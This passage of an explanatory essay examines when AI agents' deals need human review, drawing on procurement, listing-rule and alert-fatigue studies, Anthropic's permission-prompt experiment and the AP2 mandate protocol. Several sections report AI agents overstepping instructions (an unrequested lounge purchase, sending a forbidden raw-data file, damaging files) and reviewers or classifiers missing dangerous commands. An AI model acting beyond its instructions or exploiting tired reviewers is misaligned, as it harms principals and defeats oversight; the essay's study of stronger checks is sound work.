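Italy requires an open auction for nearly all public works above a certain value, which was €300,000 in the period that *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) covers. Below that value, buyers could more easily choose which firms to invite. The paper uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing projects just below the limit with projects just above it. These projects should be very similar apart from the rule, so any jump in outcomes at the limit is probably an effect of the rule. This fails if buyers adjust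 a project's value to get under the limit, so the paper leaves out road works, which showed signs of this.

Discretion made buyers more likely to award contracts to the same firm repeatedly. That could mean favouritism, or that buyers went back to firms that had done good work. In an article for VoxEU, an economic policy site, the researchers lean towards the second explanation. In their main sample, discretion didn't change the number of bidders or the winners' discounts, and the evidence that it caused delays was not robust. Repeat winners delivered faster, and firms with better records were more likely to win other contracts.

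Hungary had worse results with a rule introduced in 2011, which let public buyers skip the open auction for contracts worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000) if they invited at least three firms. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that this discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and helped firms connected to the governing party.

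An earlier draft, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017), estimates that for contracts other than construction, discretion raised prices by 6–8% and lowered the productivity of the winning firms by 10–12%. Simply comparing contracts on either side of the limit would have given 9% and about 32%. Those figures are too large because many buyers set contract values just under the limit to avoid an auction, and these buyers tended to choose less productive firms even when they held one. Szucs used data from before the reform to separate the effect of discretion from differences between the buyers who sought it and those who didn't.

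Szucs also simulated other limits. The best was around 6 million forints ($21,000), about a quarter of the actual limit. Any limit below about 15 million was better for average productivity than having no exemption from auctions. The buyers who most wanted to avoid an auction would shrink their contracts to qualify, so less money would go through the worst contracts. This result comes from a model of how Hungarian buyers behave, so the figure isn't a sound basis for a limit in a software approval policy.

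### Why the findings differ

The reforms removed different safeguards. In Punjab, Pakistan, officers no longer answered to a monitor who could block a purchase but didn't make suppliers compete, while in Hungary, buyers could skip the competition. An AI agent's human reviewer could resemble either safeguard. A reviewer who only confirms that the forms are complete is like the Punjab monitor, but one who gets a rival quote restores some of the pressure of an auction.

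The type of purchase also mattered. Printing paper is the same from every shop, so a low price is nearly all a buyer can ask for. The quality of a building is hard to specify in a contract, but Italian buyers who could invite a builder back could reward good work. A firm may therefore want to give its agent more freedom to renew with a supplier that has performed well than to choose a new one, provided someone has recorded that performance.

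Much of the remaining variation in results probably depends on what the people with discretion are like, since results differ even within Italy. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) examines a later Italian reform that gave officials more discretion over municipal works. After the reform, more contracts went to firms with a local politician among their managers or shareholders, and the winners were less productive. These effects were concentrated in lower-quality purchasing agencies.

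Tightening and loosening limits do not necessarily have opposite effects. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found in *Discretion and political favoritism* that when the Czech Republic changed its limits in 2012 and 2016, reducing discretion lowered construction prices, but increasing it left them unchanged. Reducing discretion did not lower prices on contracts that went to politically connected firms.

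All these buyers were human. An AI agent has no relatives to favor, but the person who writes its instructions might, and the agent can have faults of its own, such as giving in to a persistent seller. A firm can test this itself by copying the Pakistani design. For a few months, it could send a random half of the deals near its threshold to a reviewer, let the rest close automatically, and compare how they turn out. That would give the firm much better evidence than any of these studies, though bad deals are rare and a small firm may need years to see enough of them.

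### Keeping a limit up to date: US federal purchasing

The right threshold rises with inflation, even for the same kinds of deals, because prices and reviewers' wages go up. If prices rise 3% a year, a fixed $10,000 limit is worth about $8,600 in today's money after five years, so people end up checking deals that used to be too small to need review.

A US statute requires most federal purchasing thresholds to rise with consumer prices every five years. The latest final rule, in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 1 October 2025 and also applies the same method to thresholds that the statute doesn't cover. The rule comes from a council made up of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the Department of Defense, NASA and the General Services Administration.

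According to the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-05 Federal Acquisition Circular (FAC) 2025-06 and Associated Changes* (2025), the micro-purchase threshold, below which an official can usually buy without seeking competing quotes, rose from $10,000 to $15,000. The simplified acquisition threshold, below which officials can use shorter procedures, rose from $250,000 to $350,000. Both increases are larger than five years of inflation, partly because the statute requires rounding to the nearest $5,000 for the smaller threshold and the nearest $50,000 for the larger one.

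Emergencies have higher limits. The law firm Pillsbury gives micro-purchase thresholds of $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 overseas for contingencies such as military operations. This fits the formula, because delay is part of the cost of review. If waiting for approval makes a review 2.7 times as expensive, the threshold should rise by the same factor, roughly the step from $15,000 to $40,000. Similarly, a firm could let its agent close larger deals when a factory is about to run out of a part.

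The statute excludes some thresholds, including the one for wage rules on federal construction, which has been $2,000 since 1935. That amount bought about as much then as $47,000 does now, so the threshold, which originally exempted small jobs, now exempts almost nothing.

Indexing a limit to inflation keeps its real value constant, but it doesn't test whether the original value was right. Carril (2022) studied that question for US federal contracts in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, using a change in the threshold above which more rules apply. Contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards, and the added rules discouraged some purchases. A firm that looks only at approved deals won't see the second effect, because nobody records the deals that employees didn't bother to propose.

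The government is rewriting its purchasing rules to leave more to its officers' discretion. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, agrees that the rules need cutting but warns that cutting too much could fragment them again, when suppliers benefit from some standard elements. Approval limits for AI agents could fragment in the same way. If each department of a firm sets its own, a supplier may not know which of the firm's agents can close a $20,000 deal. That confusion can be costly because the law of apparent authority can bind the firm to a deal its agent wasn't authorized to close.

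### Removing a vote: the UK listing reform

The UK abolished an approval step instead of adjusting its limit. Many companies listed in London used to need a shareholder vote for any transaction that reached 25% of their own size on one of several ratios, which were similar to Hong Kong's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's markets, dropped this requirement on 29 July 2024. A company's board can now close such a deal without a vote, but the company has to publish information about it. Shareholders still vote on reverse takeovers and on taking the company off the exchange.

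The main argument for the change was that needing shareholder approval put London companies at a disadvantage when bidding. A seller choosing between two bidders will prefer the one whose offer doesn't depend on a vote several weeks later, so a London company might have to pay more than a private rival to win. Shareholders almost never voted a deal down, so the delay seemed pointless. The FCA also wanted to attract more companies to London, where the number listed had been falling for years. It accepted that the new rules could increase the risk to investors.

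Some large investors objected that they were losing a protection, and there is good evidence that the vote had been useful. Marco Becht, Andrea Polo and Stefano Rossi studied acquisitions by UK companies from 1992 to 2010 in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (2016). The buyers' shareholders gained a total of about $13.6 billion at the announcement of deals that needed a vote, and lost about $3 billion on deals that didn't. The researchers compared deals around the 25% limit and concluded that the vote itself caused at least part of the difference. Boards that expected a vote apparently avoided overpaying.

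The simple rule leaves out this deterrent effect. Someone who estimated q from the number of rejected deals would get almost zero and abolish the vote, even though most of its benefit came from deterring boards from proposing some deals at all. Similarly, a firm whose reviewers approve 99% of what its AI agent sends them should be careful about concluding that review is unnecessary. The reviewers may be careless, or the agent and its suppliers may be behaving well because their deals will be reviewed.

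It can be hard to judge whether an approval step worked, even afterwards. In 2010 the insurer Prudential agreed to buy AIA, an Asian rival, for $35.5 billion. Prudential's shareholders thought the price was too high, the seller refused to accept less, and Prudential dropped the deal before the shareholder vote, at a cost of about £450 million. The approval step seemed to have worked at the time, but AIA later became worth more than twice what Prudential had offered, so the shareholders may have blocked an excellent purchase.

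### When real agreement is worth its cost

The formula includes only the principal's losses. A broader question is when it is worth getting the real agreement of everyone a decision affects. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes an answer for AI systems. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Holding that negotiation every time would be too slow, so the paper suggests that an AI use substitutes that take less effort, and choose among them by weighing effort against accuracy.

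The option that takes the least effort is a fixed rule, such as never touching other people's property without permission. Simulating what the people involved would say if they bargained takes more effort, and asking them takes the most. Levine and colleagues consider asking especially important in new situations that involve several parties and require a definite agreement.

In their formula, the AI estimates how much each person gains under each method, multiplies the gains together and subtracts the cost of the method. Multiplying favours balanced outcomes, since gains of 5 and 5 give 25 while gains of 9 and 1 give 9. Here is an invented example with a buyer and a seller, in dollars.

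| Method | Gains | Product | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule | 4 and 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulate the bargaining | 4 and 6 | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| Ask both people | 5 and 5 | 25 | 6 | 19 |

Simulation gives the best result here. If every gain were three times as large, the products would be nine times as large and the results would be 180, 215 and 219, so the AI should ask instead. As with L*, higher stakes justify a method that uses more resources.

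The formula's result depends on the currency unit, though. Recording the same example in cents multiplies each product by 10,000 but each cost by only 100, so asking then gives the best result even though the deal is the same. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible version, and anyone who used it would first have to decide how to compare a product of gains with a cost. The threshold L* avoids this problem because both sides of its inequality are in dollars.

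The paper also reports an experiment with four AI models. The main test had 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. Following the usual rule was right in half of them, while in the other half breaking it would have benefited everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well when the rule was right, but worse when it was better to break it. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect in both halves but used the most computation. Models told to first choose a method, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, used an intermediate amount of computation and kept most of the accuracy.

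That is encouraging for a router, which has to make a similar choice. But the researchers wrote the cases and chose the right answers themselves, using the same contractualist standard that the simulated negotiation is meant to apply, so it isn't surprising that simulation scored well. Real principals are also less predictable than characters in a short story. In most of the mistakes examined, Claude Code's classifier assumed consent that the user had not given.

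A firm could save a lot of reviewing by having a model predict, from an approver's past decisions, how they would respond to a deal. The agent could then renegotiate any term the approver would probably refuse before sending them the deal. The approver should still make the final decision, because a prediction that they would agree doesn't mean they have agreed.

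## Rationing human attention

The threshold formula for a single deal assumes that a firm can buy a review for $100 whenever it wants one. In the short run, however, the firm has a limited number of reviewer hours each month, and time spent on one deal is unavailable for others. Those hours, and the plan for using them, are the firm's attention budget. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, who expects the shortage to be permanent where AI agents deal directly with one another: "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops."

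The hours also vary in quality because of approval fatigue.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic measured this in the study that produced the 13.6% detection rate. It published the study in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, where they decided whether Claude could run the commands it proposed. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

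Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Running both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

The testers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the later responses.

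Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little about how carefully they review them, because a careful person would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more revealing. By mid-2026, 62% of users had either turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they haven't simply stopped reading.

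These results warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used them to justify a decision about it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the next day that he accepted the argument about fatigue, but he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. The workplace was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and anyone who assumes a test environment is harmless has little reason to refuse anything.

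Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though more weakly. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and because users choose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

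The 13.6% figure could be too low or too high for deals. A contract reviewer has more time and more to lose than someone approving a command, but an expensive clause in a long contract is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database. The classifier's 89% doesn't transfer to deals either, since a clause can be dangerous solely because of what the firm has promised someone else. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply, because long runs of harmless requests are just as common in purchasing.

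If reviewers catch fewer bad deals as they work through a pile, the order of review matters. On a million-dollar deal with an expected loss of $20,000, a reviewer who catches 17% of bad deals when fresh and 5% after fifty others would save an average of $3,400 by reading it first and $1,000 by reading it last. Each trivial deal takes a few minutes to review and leaves the reviewer less alert for the deals that follow.

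### Repeated warnings and rare dangers

Hospitals met this problem decades ago with prescribing software that warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, for instance because the patient has an allergy. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The studies that assessed the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. A high approval rate can therefore also mean that the router is sending reviewers deals that don't need their review.

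In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York to study what causes alert fatigue. The clinicians' software reminded them about things like vaccines and blood tests. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline in the months after they were introduced.

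People seem to respond to how many requests arrive together and how many are repeats, not just to fatigue, although a study of records can't prove the cause. A firm whose agent proposes renewing twenty near-identical cleaning contracts would do better to show the reviewer one decision with twenty lines than twenty separate decisions.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity did not reliably affect searchers' ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but it raised the amount of evidence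 they demanded before reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Professionals such as radiologists were no more resistant than novices.

The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, since Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if their results were dramatic. The effect was also stronger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, and contract reviewers seldom get that feedback. A simpler mechanism, drifting attention, may also be involved. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed targets to it in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people.

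If 2% of deals are bad, a reviewer reads 49 good ones for each bad one and may come to expect an innocent explanation for an odd sentence, even though reading a contract is quite different from looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase.

A good router raises the share of bad deals among those the reviewer sees. In the example of the strict and lenient routers, about 1% of all small orders contained a bad clause, compared with 12% of those the strict router flagged and 64% of those the lenient one flagged. A reviewer who finds a problem in about two files out of three has good reason to keep reading. A count of the lenient router's errors leaves out this advantage.

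### Ranking deals by what a minute prevents

In the threshold formula, q·p·s·L is the average loss that a review prevents. If the review takes m minutes, each minute prevents

q·p·s·L / m

The firm should rank its deals by this figure and work down the list until the time runs out. The figure at the cut-off is the price of a minute, because the firm gives up that much by spending a minute elsewhere. In the threshold formula, this price multiplied by the length of the review replaces the fixed cost of a review. If a minute is worth $20, a ten-minute review costs $200 and a two-hour review costs $2,400, whatever the reviewer's salary.

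This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by price. The $8,000-a-year warehouse contract had an expected loss of $3,500. A ten-minute review with an even chance of catching the clause would prevent an expected $175 of loss per minute, which puts the contract near the top of the list. A million-dollar purchase of government bonds at the market price belongs near the bottom, because there is hardly anything for a reviewer to catch.

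The firm with 1,000 deals a month has 2,400 minutes of review time, or 2.4 minutes a deal if it splits the time equally. A tiered plan could instead give 120 minutes to each of the 10 large deals, 10 minutes to each of the 90 medium ones and 3 minutes to each of a random 100 of the 900 small ones. This adds up to the same 2,400 minutes (1,200 + 900 + 300).

To compare the plans, we assume that 2% of deals are bad and that the company loses the full price of each bad one. The detection rates below are guesses. A small order is short enough to check quickly, but nobody can check a million-dollar contract in 2.4 minutes.

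| Deals | Detection at 2.4 minutes each | Loss prevented | Detection under the tiered plan | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at $1 million | 5% | $10,000 | 60% | $120,000 |
| 90 at $40,000 | 15% | $10,800 | 50% | $36,000 |
| 900 at $2,000 | 40% | $14,400 | 50% of the 100 checked | $2,000 |
| Total | | $35,200 | | $158,000 |

The tiered plan prevents four and a half times as much loss with the same reviewer hours. It would still prevent more than twice as much if a two-hour review of each large contract caught only 20% of the bad ones. Reviewers also make 200 decisions a month instead of 1,000, which should reduce their fatigue, though the figures in the table don't include this effect.

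The tiered plan prevents $100 of losses per minute of review on large deals, $40 on medium ones and less than $7 on small ones. Under a strict ranking, none of the last 300 minutes would go to small orders. If spending another half hour on each large contract instead raised detection from 60% to 63%, it would prevent $6,000 of losses, three times what the random checks prevent. A minute of review would then be worth $20. At that rate, a ten-minute review would cost $200, and if it caught half of the bad deals, the threshold for review would be $20,000, double the threshold for a $100 review.

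The cutoff for human review rises with the workload. If 20 large contracts arrive in December instead of 10, at two hours each they use up all 2,400 minutes, leaving no time for the medium deals. The ranking doesn't determine whether those 90 deals should wait or close without review, which would let $3.6 million through unread because the office was busy.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, has the team budget time for checking when it plans. If there isn't enough time, the team reduces the planned work and keeps the checks. An AI system also loses autonomy immediately when the team lacks the capacity to check it. For a negotiating agent, this would mean starting fewer negotiations in December. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, and a firm that needs 90 deliveries before Christmas may not follow it. But the alternative is to let more deals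 close automatically whenever the reviewers are overworked.

The firm can also judge whether it has enough reviewers by comparing the cost of a minute of review with the losses that minute prevents. At $90 an hour, a reviewer's minute costs $1.50. If the last minute of the month still prevents $20 of losses, the firm should hire more reviewers until the two figures are much closer. Even the small-order checks would save more than they cost, since they prevent nearly $7 of losses a minute.

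### Showing reviewers what they are approving

A firm can also make each review more effective by changing what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do.

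Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that wasn't visible from a single step. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals, and the agent later asked to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked ordinary, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

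| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

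Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it (the difference between the last two rows) could be due to chance. The volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a real reviewer does, because half of the requests were forbidden.

For a deal, the equivalent of the last row would show the principal's original instruction next to one sentence stating everything the agent has now committed to, with links to the clauses. A summary such as "Renew packaging contract, $38,000" would leave out the exclusivity the agent conceded three messages earlier.

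With the short description, reviewers took 16 seconds and caught 45% of the forbidden requests. With the consequence version, they took about 17 seconds longer and caught 31 percentage points more. The extra time is well worth it for a $40,000 contract, but for the smallest orders, reviewers might do more good by using that time to check more of them.

### Random checks and planted deals

The firm spends 300 minutes a month checking random small orders, which it would never review if it went by the ranking alone. The ranking depends on an estimate that 2% of small orders are bad, and if nobody read them, nobody would notice when the estimate was wrong. Spending another half hour on each large contract instead would prevent $4,000 more in losses, so the checks cost the firm that much each month.

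If 2% of small orders are bad and the reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer will find an average of one bad order in 100 checks a month. If the share rises to 10%, the reviewer will find five. A firm that investigates whenever it finds four or more in a month would have a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and would notice the rise within the first month about three-quarters of the time. The rise costs $144,000 a month, so discovering it one month sooner saves enough to pay for three years of checks.

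Random checks may also discourage suppliers from adding bad clauses. If a supplier slips a clause worth $2,000 into one order, there is a one in nine chance that someone reads it and an even chance that the reader notices, so the overall chance of discovery is one in eighteen. The supplier still gains on average unless discovery costs it more than $34,000. Losing a good customer might cost that much, but deleting the clause costs nothing. To deter suppliers, the firm therefore needs to do more than correct the clause.

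The firm has to pick the sample of orders at random. If the negotiating agent picks it, or the firm checks every ninth order, someone can learn which orders won't be checked. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of an AI system's output and adjust from there. For this firm, that would mean spending 540 minutes checking 180 small orders, nearly a quarter of its time budget.

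Random checks measure the quality of deals without showing whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 orders may have had 100 good orders or may have missed the bad ones. Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, then immediately telling the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. Their participants searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

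The benefit was narrow, however. When every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. A firm that planted only contracts with unlimited liability would probably train its reviewers to find only that fault. It would need to plant a variety of faults, including new ones.

Ten planted contracts at ten minutes each would take 100 minutes a month, about 4% of the budget, and would give the firm its own estimate of q in place of a guess. The software must ensure that approving a planted contract never sends an acceptance to a real supplier. The firm could also have a second person read the largest deals. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan, though a second reader doubles the time. Bara expects tests like these to be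 among the first things teams drop under pressure.

### Queues and deadlines

A plan that fills all 2,400 minutes works only if deals arrive on schedule. When they arrive at random, the queue grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average time from a deal's arrival to a decision is

length of a review / share of the reviewer's time that is free

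Reviewers need some idle time to answer quickly. If reviews take ten minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a deal takes 50 minutes on average, including the wait. At 95% it takes over three hours, and at 100% the queue never stops growing.

A long queue puts pressure on the reviewer, nearly all of it towards approval. Colleagues complain about the delay, and suppliers' offers expire. Approving a deal takes seconds, while refusing one requires an explanation and usually brings the deal back for another round. A mistaken approval may go unnoticed for a year.

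The evidence for this is mostly self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Time pressure was one factor that reduced their scrutiny. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One practitioner complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also named time pressure, along with information overload, as contributing to alert fatigue. People may not judge their own carelessness well, so the real figures could be higher.

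The firm can decide what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, an overloaded reviewer approves deals without opening them. If silence counts as refusal, the firm loses some good deals, but it can see that it is losing them and add reviewers. The agent can also negotiate the deadline, like any other term. A supplier that refuses to hold a $40,000 offer open until the next morning may have a good reason, or may be hoping that nobody reads the terms closely.

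### Asking about plans instead of single deals

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so a firm might do better to have its reviewers approve plans. Before an agent negotiates, a person would approve what it is trying to buy, from whom and within what limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval among the ways designers of AI agents already try to reduce fatigue.

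The two percentages don't prove that people judge plans better. Plans may be wrong more often, and rejecting one may only mean the user wants a change. But a plan arrives before anyone has invested in the result, when it is still easy to object. It also shows what the individual steps are for, which the volunteers in the invoice example had trouble working out from a single request.

Broad standing rules are less promising. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including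 spending money and deleting things.

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. That is over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the bad requests were so common and there were only 18 decisions to make. The rate for the group with rules was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

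Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who had set rules then approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. They reported no less control than the other group, and setting the rules took up most of the time saved by having fewer prompts. The categories were also very broad. A useful limit has to settle the decision in advance, which "ask me" doesn't do, but few people want to say "never" to all spending. A buyer can easily require, though, that packaging cost under $5,000 an order, come from three named suppliers and involve no promise of exclusivity.

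Long negotiations may need a human check partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing when an AI agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. The model weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this approach to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.54% faster with it. An agent negotiating a million-dollar contract could likewise stop once the main terms are clear but before it has agreed to any of them. The reviewer would then spend part of the two hours at a stage when the firm can still change direction without going back on an offer.

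Suppose the firm's 900 small orders fall into ten categories. Reviewing each category's plan for half an hour takes 300 minutes, the same as the random checks, and covers every order instead of one in nine. But reviewers can't tell from a plan whether the agent followed it. If they review the plans once a quarter, that takes an average of 100 minutes a month and leaves 200 for random checks, enough to read 66 orders and compare each with its plan.

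## How deals close in the automatic tier

A reviewer who approves an agent's plan still has to trust the agent to follow it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, reduces the need for that trust when an agent shops for a consumer. The consumer signs a mandate, an advance authorisation with limits such as a price and an expiry date. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against those limits before any money moves.

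### Buying while the user is away

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the first, the user is present and approves the finished purchase, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. In the second, the user is absent and has approved only the limits, so the purchase belongs to the automatic tier. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. AP2's *Flow Examples* breaks such a purchase down roughly as follows.

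1. The agent repeats back what it understands the user to want and drafts two "open" mandates. One covers what it may buy and from whom, and the other covers the payment.
2. A trusted screen shows the user these limits, and the user approves them with a check such as a fingerprint. The software behind the screen, which may not include a language model, then signs both mandates.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
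4. The agent fills in two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own secret key. The open mandates name the matching public key, so nobody else can use them.
5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the items against the limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
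7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

All of these checks must run in fixed code, even at a company that uses AI to talk to customers, so the agent can't get past the $100 limit by persuasion. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from the checkout's contents. If the merchant changes the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

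A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit can return an error and bring the user back to approve the purchase, which moves the deal into the human tier. This could happen often with vague requests. The documentation gives another example, a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. Fixed code can check the price, but it can't judge which seats count as near unless someone has listed the acceptable ones.

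### What the signatures prove

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's, on the open mandates | Someone approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits describe what the user wants |
| Merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offered these items at this price | Whether the price is good |
| Agent's, on the closed mandates | The holder of the agent's key chose this purchase | Whether the agent compared other offers, or fell for a trick |
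| Processor's, on the payment receipt | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the shoes arrive |

AP2 lets the company that provides the agent make the first signature with its own key on the user's behalf. That makes the signature weaker, because the merchant has to trust the company's word that the user agreed.

The signatures don't prove that the purchase was wise. If the agent pays $99 for shoes that another shop sells for $70, every check still passes.

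AP2 also offers few standard limits. In its *Checkout Mandate*, the only standard limits on the purchase itself are a list of merchants and a list of items with quantities. The *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the payment, including a range of amounts, a total budget and a range of dates. There is no standard limit on returns, although the sample checkout includes a 30-day return policy. An agent could therefore choose a $95 pair that the user can't return over a $97 pair that they can. A router that considers reversibility would need a limit that AP2 doesn't yet supply.

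Developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify exactly how code should evaluate them. That would be easy for a minimum return period but much harder for "no promise of exclusivity". AP2 suits goods with a product number better than it suits supplier contracts. In the sample, the user authorises one pair of gold trainers from one shop for one hour, which leaves an agent little to negotiate except the price.

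Mandates reduce the risk from apparent authority, because a merchant whose own software has just rejected a purchase can hardly say it believed the agent was allowed to make it. The agent must also show each company only the limits that company needs to check, so the merchant needn't learn the most the user would pay. But a merchant that processes its own payments might see that figure. It would already have signed its price for that purchase, but it could use the figure in later negotiations.

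If the user disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw. AP2 leaves others to decide who pays.

### A draft, not yet a standard

Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, explains that AP2 defines how a user's consent passes between the companies involved, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank or merchant can check independently.

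The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation for its payments group to evaluate and develop further. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a September article by the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, lists the main tasks as still to be done, including giving users a way to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. So as of late 2026, companies can build on version 0.2, but its details may change.

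It may also compete with a system from EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo is working on its own way to register and retrieve what a consumer authorised. Consumers may hesitate to use either system. PYMNTS's research arm found that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

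### Walmart's supplier negotiations

Businesses were letting software close supplier deals before consumers had shopping agents. Walmart began doing so in 2021 with a chatbot from Pactum, which sells automated negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes the early results.

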